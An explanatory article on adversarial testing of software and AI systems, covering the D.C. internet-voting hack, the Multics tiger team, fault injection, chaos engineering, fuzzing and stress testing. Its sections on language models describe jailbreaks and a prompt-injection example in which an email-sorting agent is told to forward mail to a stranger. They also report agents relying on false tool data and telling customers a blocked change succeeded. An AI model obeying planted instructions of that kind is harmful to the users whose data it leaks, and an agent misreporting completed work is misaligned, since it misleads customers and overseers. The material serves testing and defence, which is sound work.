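# Adversarial testing of software and AI systems before deployment

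## Why testers try to break a system before release

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail, rather than confirming that it works in expected use. Engineers do it in three main ways. Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a flipped bit or a lost message, to see whether the system detects and survives it. Stress testing means pushing a system beyond its normal load, or into a severe scenario, to find where and how it fails. In red teaming, people or programs act as the system's adversary with its owner's permission. Banks, vehicle makers and industrial plant operators use some mix of these methods, and AI model developers have used them too since about 2022.

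In 2010, for example, the elections board in Washington, D.C. planned to let voters living overseas return their ballots through a website. Voters would log in with credentials sent by post, download the ballot as a PDF, mark it, upload it and then see a thank-you page. Someone had apparently tested the site's error handling too, because the server still held files of the wrong type, of the sort programmers use for such tests. Shortly before real voting was to begin, the board ran a mock election and invited anyone to attack the system.

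*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a University of Michigan team took almost complete control of the server within 48 hours of its going live. The team's first account, Princeton CITP's *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot*, gave the figure as 36 hours. The team replaced every stored ballot with their own, worked out how nearly all the voters had voted, and made the thank-you page play their university's fight song. Officials noticed nothing until someone on a mailing list asked what the song was. The elections board then dropped its plan for online ballot return.

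The vulnerability was in a single line of code. After each upload, the server passed the ballot file's name to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Because the programmer had put the name in double quotation marks instead of single ones, the shell would run a command hidden inside it.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable systems divide such an event into three steps. The fault is the cause, in this case a wrong quotation mark, though it could also be a broken wire or a bit flipped by radiation. The error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, in this case a command running on the server that no programmer had put there. The failure occurs when the error affects the system's output and the system stops delivering the service it should, as when a voter's ballot is replaced with somebody else's.

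A fault may lie dormant for years without causing an error. This one probably would have, since an honest voter would have no reason to use a shell command as the name of a ballot file. An error may not lead to a failure if a checksum, a backup computer or an alert administrator catches it in time. Fault coverage is the probability that a system detects and handles a fault, given that the fault occurs. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault and measure how the system responds. A red team mostly works with faults already in the system and looks for inputs that turn them into failures.

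### Four choices in every test

Anyone who tries to break a system has to decide what to disturb, how to search for failures, what counts as a failure and when to stop. Testers do not always write these choices down, but readers can learn little from the result without knowing them.

Testers choose what to disturb based on a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what access, knowledge and goal, or what else might go wrong. For a satellite's computer, the threat model may include only radiation and no human attacker. The Michigan team played an outsider who starts from public information, which included the source code. Some observers thought this gave the team an unfair advantage. Wolchok and colleagues answer that a real attacker could buy the code from an insider or steal it from a developer's computer. Researchers are not allowed to do either, so giving them the code makes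 the test more realistic.

The team found the flaw simply by reading the code for a few hours, concentrating on the places where outside data came in. Testers can also automate the search. In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, evaluated Multics, an operating system that let many users share one computer. Their program, which they called the subverter, ran one of 22 tests every minute, such as trying to write to memory without permission. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the original report, which records nearly 70,000 attempts over 1,100 hours of operation. No component failed in a way that affected security. But while experimenting with the subverter, they found a sequence of instructions that made the hardware skip its access check. This was a design error, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, indicated informally that it came from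 a modification to one machine, which engineers then copied to all the others.

A test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. The subverter's oracle was simple, since a forbidden operation either goes through or does not. The Michigan team named its goals in advance (seize control, unmask secret ballots, alter the outcome), and success at those is nearly as easy to judge. Doubtful medical advice is harder to judge because two competent people may disagree about it.

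Testers usually stop because they run out of money or time. Karger and Schell had less than half of one person's working time and aimed to find one vulnerability each in hardware, software and procedures. The Michigan team stopped looking for new ways to break in once it had one, although it noticed others in passing. For instance, the key that protected login sessions was still the default from the published code, which, together with a second mistake, would have let an attacker submit a ballot for every voter. A list of findings therefore includes only what the testers found before they stopped, and many flaws may remain after the owner fixes everything on it.

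### What a passed test proves

A claim that a system is safe covers every input and circumstance the system will meet. One counterexample refutes it, whereas a passed test shows only that the system worked in one case. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the standard statement of this in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970): "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He had given a shorter version at a software conference in 1969.

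People usually quote Dijkstra's sentence without the argument before it, which concerns a computer at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such pairs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At 20 microseconds per multiplication, trying them all takes 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or roughly 11,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but its owner needs all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Larger programs are also less likely to be entirely correct. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about p<sup>N</sup>. With a thousand parts at 99.9 per cent each, that is 37 per cent.

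Dijkstra was thinking of ordinary users, whose inputs are generally not malicious. An attacker can choose an input from the negligible fraction that testers missed, and can repeatedly trigger a fault that would affect only one honest user in a billion.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly notes that testing can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs and the tests try them all. Even when there are infinitely many, tests settle the matter for the inputs they covered. Few systems worth attacking are small enough to test exhaustively. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box, so one has to look at its structure. He had proofs in mind, but the advice also helps testers. The Michigan team found its flaw by reading the code. In the server's logs, it saw only a handful of simple,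 failed probes by the other participants in the trial.

If those others had been the only testers, the trial would have ended in a null result, meaning a test campaign that found no failure. Wolchok and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a null result, because testers tend to have fewer resources and weaker incentives than real attackers, or may just be less lucky. Schneier, in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, also worried that the public would read meaning into a system's survival. A null result is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how many tests there were and how closely they resembled the real threat.

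A test that finds nothing is almost no evidence that a system is free of malicious code triggered by a secret key. As part of their evaluation, Karger and Schell planted a trap door, hidden code that lets in anyone who knows how to trigger it, in the Multics development system at MIT. They made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Although the published report hinted at the trap door's existence, nobody found it until about a year later, when an intensive audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. Karger and Schell conclude that neither quality assurance nor friendly hackers can find this kind of code, because the testers do not know the key.

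### Neighbouring practices

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, which testing cannot do. People have verified complete operating system kernels, as Brucker (2016) points out in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, despite the usual objection that verification costs too much. But a proof applies to a model of the system and depends on assumptions. For example, a proof about Multics software that assumed the processor checked every memory access would have been mathematically sound but wrong about the actual machine.

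A benchmark scores every system on the same fixed set of tasks, which makes it good for comparing systems. An adversarial tester adjusts each attempt based on the last one and cares more about the worst result than the average. Testers can build a benchmark from known attacks, but it then measures resistance only to those attacks.

Auditors compare a system's design, records and procedures with a standard, but they may never test the running system, so they can miss weaknesses. The D.C. network, for example, had an intrusion detection device, which could have met a checklist requirement, but the device could not read the encrypted connections used in the attack.

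A penetration test is a kind of adversarial testing in which specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope, usually with the staff's knowledge, and report the weaknesses they find. In a full red team exercise, the testers pursue a goal by any route the rules allow, including deceiving employees or walking into the building. The defenders, called the blue team, get no warning, and the exercise also tests how well they detect and respond to the attack. The terms are used loosely, and the Michigan researchers call their attack a penetration test even though they left the fight song partly to see whether the administrators would notice.

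### Where the methods came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. These exercises tested plans more than machines, and the red team's task was to think as the opponent would.

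Computer security arrived at the practice separately. Majumdar and colleagues date the first security red teams to the 1980s and associate the older name, "tiger team", with the 1990s, but the name already appears in Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), which describes work done from March 1972 to June 1973. The Air Force wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to share one computer in the Pentagon. It had proposed a project to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough already, so the Air Force set out to produce evidence that it was not. Karger and Schell rehearsed their attacks on a Multics machine at an Air Force centre, then attacked the one at MIT, where they reached the password file. They followed rules that would be familiar today: they did no real harm, worked under contracts that allowed security testing,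 and published nothing until the holes they described were closed.

Their report recommended rebuilding the system around a core small enough to be proved correct, rather than using more tiger teams. A tiger team, they wrote, can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none, which is the same point Dijkstra made.

Fault-tolerant computers carried spare units and checking circuits that did nothing until something broke, and in normal use parts broke too rarely to show whether the protection worked. Engineers therefore caused faults themselves, for example by forcing a signal line to a fixed value, and recorded how often the machine detected the fault and recovered. Programmers developed similar methods, such as error seeding, which plants known bugs to estimate how many unknown ones remain, and fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until it crashes. The subverter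 has something in common with both security testing and fault testing, since Karger and Schell wrote it to catch random hardware failures that an attacker could exploit.

AI developers took up red teaming later than the military and the security field did. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a background in one of those fields. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what they describe as the biggest AI red teaming exercise up to then. They also criticize the practice for having since narrowed to finding flaws in the model alone.

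### Language models and agents as targets

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and they may add filters or restrict who has access. Any such measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour is called a safeguard. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards should prevent. A crude example is a forbidden request presented as a scene in a play. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a terminal, over many steps, so its mistakes can include deleting a file or sending a payment as well as writing a bad sentence.

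Prompt injection is an instruction planted in a model's input, often in outside content, that diverts the model from its user's or developer's instructions. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might read a message that tells it to forward the others to a stranger. If the agent does so, the attack has worked without the attacker logging in. A similar flaw affected the D.C. ballots, where a file name that should have been treated as data ran as a command. Developers could fix that flaw by using a different quotation mark. A language model has no equivalent mark because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Training can make it better at telling them apart but can't guarantee that it will.

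In AI systems, failures are also harder to trace to a fault than in conventional software. A tester who finds a working jailbreak usually cannot identify the fault that allowed it, because the behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters rather than a line of code that somebody wrote. The same input may work on one attempt and not on the next.

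## Injecting faults and malformed inputs

In fault injection, the tester causes the fault and so knows what it is from the start, unlike in a search for jailbreaks. Car makers have to inject faults into safety-related electronics, and makers of industrial safety controllers do the same.

### The four parts of a campaign

*Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera et al., 1990) proposed injecting physical faults into a working prototype that includes both hardware and software. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes et al., 1993) described a fault injection campaign in terms of four sets, abbreviated FARM. The faults (F) are what testers inject. The activations (A) are the tasks they give the system during the test, which are needed because a fault has no effect in a part the system isn't using. The readouts (R) are what testers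 record, and the measures (M) are the figures they calculate from those records.

Experiments on MARS, a fault-tolerant computer for real-time control from the Vienna University of Technology, show what goes into each set. MARS consists of several small computers, or nodes, on a shared network. Its designers wanted every node to be fail-silent, meaning that a broken node sends either nothing or a message that the others can recognize as wrong. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) reports how well the nodes met this goal under four kinds of injected fault.

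In the software part of that study, the faults were single flipped bits at random places in a program's code or data. For the activations, the node ran a program that keeps a ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plate, using simulated data instead of the usual camera input. The readouts were the error logs that a node saves before it shuts itself down, along with a record of any wrong or missing messages. The team used these to work out how many errors each of the node's checks caught and how often a wrong message got through.

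In each run, the node under test and an identical "golden" node did the same work on the same data, while a third node checked the messages of both. When the faulty node detected an error, or its messages differed from the golden node's, the third node cut the faulty node's power. The faulty node then restarted and sent its saved log, and a workstation reloaded the program for the next run. The golden node served as the test oracle, which works only if two healthy nodes always produce identical messages in the same order. The team first confirmed this in long runs without faults.

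Arlat and colleagues recommend running many experiments, with both the faults and the workload drawn at random from what the system will meet in service. They also track whether each fault becomes an error and whether the system detects and tolerates it. Sometimes an error seems to disappear without any check detecting it. This is hard to interpret because either some unobserved mechanism removed the error or it is still there and the experiment ended too soon.

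### Fault coverage

If testers inject 2,000 faults and the system handles 1,980 of them, the estimated fault coverage is 1,980/2,000 = 0.99. The standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/2,000), or about 0.0022, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.99 ± 0.004.

Coverage doesn't measure how often faults occur. The rate of unhandled faults is the fault rate multiplied by one minus the coverage. If this machine suffers one fault per 1,000 hours, it will mishandle one about every 100,000 hours. A machine with a coverage of only 0.95 would mishandle fewer faults over the same period if its parts broke a tenth as often.

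Even after 2,000 experiments, this narrow interval leaves the time between mishandled faults, which is what the owner cares about, uncertain by more than a factor of two. The machine mishandles a fault about every 71,000 hours at a coverage of 0.986, and about every 167,000 hours at 0.994. The calculation assumes that the main danger is a mishandled fault rather than a shortage of spare parts. Arlat and colleagues consider this the normal case for fault-tolerant systems, especially when a mission is short compared with the time between faults.

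Testers have to decide whether faults that never cause an error count as handled. Suppose that of 2,000 injected faults, 800 stayed dormant, the system handled 1,180 and it failed on 20. Coverage is 0.99 if the dormant faults count as handled, and 1,180/1,200, or 0.983, if they are left out. Both figures are legitimate, but the first should be used with the rate at which faults occur and the second with the rate at which faults turn into errors, which is 60 per cent as high in this example. Either pairing gives the same failure rate. Using a coverage figure with the wrong rate makes the system look better or worse than it is.

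Speed also matters, because detecting an error does little good after the computer has sent the wrong command. Arlat and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has responded within t of the fault. Testers can only observe each run for a limited time, and they count a run with no response by the end as a failure, even though the system might have responded later. The estimate therefore tends to be too low.

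### Physical and software faults

The MARS study is unusual because it applied four fault-injection methods to the same design with the same program, in laboratories in Gothenburg, Toulouse, Vienna and Berlin.

| Method | What the testers disturbed | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ion radiation | Memory cells inside a chip, with particles from californium-252 | Reaches places that no probe can | The testers cannot choose the moment and have little say over the place |
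| Pin forcing | Signals on a chip's pins, held briefly at 0 or 1 | Good control over place and, on slower circuits, time | Impractical on fast, densely integrated chips |
| Electromagnetic interference | A whole circuit board or one chip, with bursts from a commercial generator | Easy to set up | Slight changes in voltage gave quite different results |
| Software bit flips | The program's code or data, before loading | Cheap, and the testers can repeat a run exactly | Cannot target the lower hardware layers, and up to 42 per cent of the flips had no visible effect |

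The methods largely produced different errors. The hardware's own checks usually caught the errors from physical injection. Flipping bits in the program's code had a broadly similar effect, but bits flipped in its data mostly got past the hardware and tripped the checks in the application software. None of the software flips set off the special error detectors on the circuit board, such as the memory parity check. Arlat and colleagues warn that their results don't justify calling those detectors useless, as a team that had used only software injection might have done.

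Radiation also exposed an unexpected failure. MARS could run each task twice and compare the answers, which in principle catches any brief disturbance. Yet with this switched on, 0.5 per cent of the errors from radiation in the application processor still produced a wrong message. The team suspected a latch-up, a kind of short circuit inside the chip that lasts long enough to spoil both runs in the same way. When they added a third run with a known correct answer, the wrong messages stopped and the extra check caught 0.8 per cent of errors. This supports the explanation, but the team could not prove it without monitoring the processor in more detail.

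Despite such differences, software injection had become the preferred method by 2003, and often the only practical one. Unlike a particle beam, it can also imitate a programmer's mistakes. Testers change the code, such as by turning a plus into a minus or deleting a check for an empty value, and see whether the rest of the system copes. Programmers use the same technique to check their tests. If a test suite still passes after someone has broken the program, it fails to cover that fault.

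Testers may also leave a component unchanged and alter its output, so that other components receive an error code, an exception or corrupted data. This is quick and doesn't require the component's source code, which is useful when the component comes from another company.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix runs on thousands of servers, and its engineers change code or settings hundreds of times a day. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that the company cannot reproduce the whole system for a test. Netflix therefore injects faults into the service while customers are using it, a practice known as chaos engineering.

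The first tool, Chaos Monkey, picked running virtual machines at random and shut them down during working hours. Netflix's engineers learned to expect this and designed their services to survive it. The company then ran larger exercises. About once a month, in one called Chaos Kong, it simulated the failure of an entire region of Amazon's cloud and sent the traffic elsewhere.

Fault injection is meant as an experiment in which engineers choose a measurable output that shows the system is healthy, predict that it will stay the same despite the fault, and then try to disprove that prediction. Netflix mostly uses the number of customers who start a video each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. Processor load would be a worse choice because it can rise without any customer noticing.

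*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch the video from the beginning. To check this, the platform sets up two small copies of the server cluster that calls the service. It sends requests from a random 1 per cent of users to one copy, where every call to the bookmark service returns an error. Requests from another 1 per cent go to the other copy, which runs normally. The platform then compares how many people in each group manage to start a video.

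An experiment could cause a real outage, so Netflix limits the damage. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work, and together they may affect no more than 5 per cent of a region's traffic. The usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, too old for an emergency, so a separate system counts successful and failed video starts every second. The platform stops the experiment if the harm to customers is too great.

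One experiment added about 900 milliseconds of delay to calls from one service to another. The calling service's timeout was too long, so all its worker threads were soon stuck waiting and it began rejecting new work. Engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout. Anyone could have read the settings beforehand, but how they interacted only became clear when the calls were delayed.

Netflix's experiments can also miss faults. In one, a service returned errors and the rest of the system coped. Later, in a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not tested this fault because the tool could inject only one type of error at each point. A fault that affects only one brand of television can go unnoticed too, because too few customers own that brand to change the total.

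Few Netflix teams used the platform regularly until a central team began generating experiments for them. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources on running experiments in production, although this is one of the method's main principles.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

A coverage of 0.99 describes only the faults that the testers chose. It applies to the system in use only if those faults resemble the ones that will occur. For faults caused by radiation, engineers can judge the resemblance reasonably well from physics. This is harder for software, because the bugs that matter are the ones nobody found before release.

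One way to weed out unrealistic faults is to discard those that the program's ordinary tests catch, because a real bug of that kind would probably not have survived until release. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, applied this idea to more than 40,000 faults in a database system and found that 15 per cent would not realistically have escaped testing. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* covers three real systems and over 3.8 million experiments, and puts the share at up to 72 per cent.

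In the worst case, 1,440 of the 2,000 faults in the earlier campaign (72 per cent) were of the easy kind and the system handled all of them. The 20 failures would then all come from the other 560 faults, and coverage for realistic faults would be 540/560, or about 0.964. The system would mishandle realistic faults at about 3.6 times the rate measured in the campaign.

Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, note that injecting error codes and corrupted values at the boundary between components has exposed weaknesses in fragile systems, but that it is also unclear whether these errors resemble what real bugs produce. The difference matters when the aim is to quantify reliability. It may matter little to someone looking for weaknesses, because the owner can fix a crash even if the error that triggered it is unlikely.

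### Error seeding

Error seeding uses planted bugs to measure the testers rather than the system. The idea came from air defence, where radar operators spent hours watching for aircraft that rarely appeared. Supervisors added false signals to the screen to keep the operators alert, and could also see how many signals the operators missed. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested doing something similar to overconfident programmers, and Harlan Mills of IBM soon turned it into a way to estimate how many bugs remain.

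Suppose someone secretly plants 100 bugs in a program, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 real bugs. If they find real bugs at the same rate as planted ones, the 40 are 80 per cent of the real bugs, so the program had 40/0.8 = 50 real bugs and 10 are still there. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

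The estimate is accurate only if planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, and they are probably easier. A person who plants a hundred bugs tends to make small local changes, while the real bugs that survive may depend on a rare combination of events. If the testers found 80 per cent of the planted bugs but only 40 per cent of the real ones, the program had 100 real bugs and 60 remain, six times the estimate of 10. The studies of injected software faults give good reason for this concern, because ordinary tests catch so many of those faults.

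### Malformed inputs

Testers can also leave the system and its surroundings unchanged and send it inputs that no sensible user would. Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon University project in the 1990s, tested operating systems this way. Programs use function calls to request operations from an operating system, such as reading 100 bytes from a file. For each type of value a call accepts, the researchers listed valid and awkward values. A file might be open, closed or nonexistent, and a length might be zero or negative. Ballista then tried combinations of these values and recorded whether the machine crashed, the program hung or stopped abnormally, or the call returned a proper error.

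Some system calls accepted invalid input and reported success, a failure that is difficult to detect automatically. Philip Koopman and John DeVale looked for these failures by comparing operating systems. If one system rejected a call and another reported success for the same call, the second had probably failed silently. *Comparing the Robustness of POSIX Operating Systems* (1999) reported results for 13 systems. Even the best handled system calls badly in 12.6 per cent of tests, with each function weighted equally.

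Fuzzing needs less preparation. In 1988 Barton Miller, of the University of Wisconsin, was connected to a Unix computer over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised how often they crashed ordinary programs. He had his students write a generator of random characters, called *fuzz*, and feed its output to the standard Unix utilities. They used a simple oracle, under which a program failed if it crashed or hung. Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So published the results in 1990. They had tried almost 90 utilities on seven versions of Unix, and could crash between a quarter and a third of those on each version. Many of the programs that crashed had written past the end of an array or had not checked whether an operation had succeeded.

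Miller's group has repeated the experiment several times. In 2020, using much the same simple method, it made 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD. These failure rates were somewhat higher than those in the group's 1995, 2000 and 2006 studies.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. If a program reads a file only when it begins with four specific bytes, a random file has one chance in 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, of passing this check. Coverage-guided fuzzers solve much of this problem by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches. (Coverage here means the share of code that ran, and is unrelated to fault coverage.) AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made the technique popular.

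The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and a version of the program that records which branches run. It picks an input, changes it slightly, perhaps by flipping a bit or splicing in part of another file, and runs the program. If the new input reaches code that no earlier one did, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. It discards all other inputs and repeats the process, often thousands of times per second.

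Suppose the program does the four-byte check one byte at a time. When the fuzzer finds the right first byte, the program moves on to the second comparison, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. Trying every value at each position in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts instead of billions. Zalewski once started AFL with a file containing only the word "hello" and ran it on a program that reads JPEG images. After some hours, AFL had produced valid images without any information about the format.

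Crashes make bugs easy to detect, but many serious bugs don't cause one. The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014, allowed anyone to read up to 64 kilobytes at a time from a web server's memory, including passwords and keys, while the server kept running normally. Fuzzers therefore often run programs with a sanitizer, which is extra code that checks for illegal operations. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program if it touches one. The program runs about half as fast, but silent errors become crashes that the fuzzer can detect. Sanitizers still don't detect incorrect results, such as a tax program calculating the wrong tax. To find those, testers need a specification or a second program to compare the results with.

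### How much the fuzzer has yet to find

Someone has to decide when to stop a fuzzer that has found nothing new for a while. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Marcel Böhme applied their solution to fuzzing in 2018. Count the behaviours, such as paths through the code, that have turned up exactly once so far, and divide by the number of inputs tried. The result estimates the chance that the next input will show a behaviour that has not turned up before:

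P(new) ≈ f<sub>1</sub>/n

If a fuzzer has tried 1,000,000 inputs and 20 paths have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in 1,000,000, or one in 50,000. This is because 20 of the inputs tried so far took a path that no other input took. An input picked at random from the million has a 20 in 1,000,000 chance of being one of them, and the next input should have about the same chance of taking a path that none of the earlier ones did.

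If no input has crashed the program yet, the first crash will be a new behaviour, so the next input should be no more likely to cause a crash than to cause any new behaviour. But the formula for estimating that likelihood assumes that the inputs are independent and come from an unchanging source, and a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its source whenever an input increases coverage. More importantly, the estimate applies only to the inputs that this fuzzer generates, and an attacker generates different ones.

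### AI models as bug finders

Until recently, a person had to write the small program that connects a fuzzer to the code under test. Language models can now write that program. They can also find bugs the way the Michigan team did, by reading the code, and then write a test to check whether a suspected bug is real.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a good measure of this in August 2025. The organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. The competing systems, which combined language models with fuzzers and other tools and worked without human help, found 54 of these and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. By the seeding formula, the code would have contained about 23 unplanted flaws that such systems could find, although here too the planted ones may have been easier.

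Early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, said its latest release fixed 271 more that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. A test can run a faulty line many times without supplying the values that make it fail. These are the companies' own accounts, but Mozilla at least had to examine and fix the bugs.

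A bug report from an AI model may be false, so somebody has to confirm it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, ended the project's rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of plausible but false ones, many of them apparently written by AI. He said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports he received in 2025 were genuine. A fuzzer provides evidence of a bug by supplying an input that crashes the program, and the better AI systems now do the same.

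Language models can also plan chaos experiments on live services. *ChaosEater* (2025) describes a system in which they start by specifying the measurable output that should stay steady.

### Injecting faults into AI agents

Researchers have also started to inject faults into AI agents, in some cases by flipping bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb any part of a language model at any moment while it produces an answer. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a campaign that flips two bits in one of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The bits stay flipped while the agent works, so each later step uses the same faulty model. The campaign covers 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, including 8 to 13 fault-free runs of every task. The fault-free runs are necessary because an agent may fail a task on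 one run and complete it on the next even without a fault. MARS needed only one golden node because a healthy node always gave the same answer.

Faults in an agent's tools are closer to what its users will encounter. An airline's booking system may respond late, return data in the wrong format or give a wrong price. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) covers such faults, injected at a standard interface through which agents call tools, and concludes that using a larger model does not make agents more tolerant of faults. Testers can also corrupt what the agent sends. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes replacing an argument in a tool call with a wrong but correctly formatted one, and comparing the outcome with a run of the same task without the change.

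When a tool returns wrong data that looks right, an agent could often notice the problem by checking. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) injected four faults of this kind into simulated retail and airline tasks, across five agent configurations and 1,191 faulted runs. One fault moved the return date of a trip earlier. Another blocked a change to a reservation while the tool still reported success, which the agent could discover by looking up the reservation again.

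If the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed, it may have ignored the contrary evidence, or it may not have looked yet. To distinguish these cases, He and colleagues recorded when the evidence appeared and when the agent first used the affected information. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and the evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27 it appeared afterwards, so the agent had not ignored it when it first used the information.

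In conventional fault injection, testers decide what the system will see, but an agent chooses which records to look up and in what order, so the same fault can test different things from one run to the next. Automated analysis of the logs only partly helps. He and colleagues found that it could detect whether an agent had relied on the false information, but could not reliably find the step at which the agent first did so.

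## Stress testing with overload and crisis scenarios

A system can fail because it has more to do than it can handle, even when nothing in it is broken and every input is valid. Engineers stress test a website by sending it more traffic than usual. The equivalent for a bank is a severe recession, which supervisors can't create for a test, so they calculate its effects instead.

### Load, spike and endurance tests

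In a load test, testers raise the traffic step by step to the highest level they expect, and record how long replies take and how many requests fail. If they continue past that level, they learn how much traffic the system can handle and what it does when overloaded. Some systems turn a few users away and serve the rest, while others stop serving anyone.

In a spike test, traffic rises all at once, as it does when concert tickets go on sale. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 80, but for one minute it gets 150. By the end of that minute, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one must wait 30 seconds. When arrivals drop back to 80, the server clears the queue at only 20 a second, which takes another two and a half minutes. This assumes customers wait for the page to load. If they reload it after ten seconds, they add more requests to the queue, and arrivals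 may stay above 100 long after the original rush is over.

An endurance test keeps traffic at an ordinary level for days to find problems that build up slowly. A program might fail to release one kilobyte of memory after each request. At 80 requests a second, it loses about 0.3 gigabytes in an hour, which nobody would notice in a short test. A server with 16 gigabytes of free memory would run out in a little over two days.

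### Why delay grows sharply near capacity

Queueing theory explains why a system that seems comfortable at 80 per cent of capacity can become unusable at 99 per cent. Take a single server that can handle μ requests a second on average, while λ arrive. Both the gaps between arrivals and the handling times vary at random (in the standard model, they follow exponential distributions). A new request finds L others in the system on average. It has to wait for those and then for its own turn, at an average of 1/μ each, so its mean time in the system is

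W = (L + 1)/μ

The average number in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request stays, so L = λW. Putting this into the first equation gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With μ = 100, the mean time is 17 milliseconds at 40 arrivals a second, 50 milliseconds at 80, 100 milliseconds at 90 and one second at 99. At 100 there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing. The server can't use past idle time to handle later arrivals, so when it is nearly always busy it has almost no spare time to clear a random burst.

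Testers who measured the delay at 40 and 80 arrivals and drew a straight line through the two points would predict about 66 milliseconds at 99 arrivals, but the true delay is 15 times as long. A half-minute test at 99 arrivals could still miss this delay, because a queue that close to capacity takes several minutes to reach its average length.

The program that generates the traffic can also hide overload problems. Often it simulates a fixed number of customers, each of whom waits for a reply before sending another request. When the server slows down, the simulated customers send requests less often, so the overload never develops. Real customers keep arriving no matter how long others have been waiting.

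Real systems have many servers and more complicated randomness, so engineers don't rely on this formula for exact figures. But the sharp rise near capacity also appears in more realistic models, which is why testers need to raise the load to the expected peak and somewhat beyond it.

### The TSB migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform over one weekend. It had been renting its old systems from Lloyds, its former owner. The IT company of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had built the replacement. The data moved successfully, but when the new platform opened, many customers could not log in or make payments, and some saw other people's accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. In 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million.

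In its 2019 independent review for TSB's board, the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the platform was not ready for the whole customer base and that Sabadell's IT company was not ready to run it. Two data centres were to share the live traffic, but the load tests covered only one, so nobody had seen how the two behaved together under a full load. IBM, which TSB called in during the first days of the crisis, also reported that the performance tests had not provided the evidence of capacity the bank needed.

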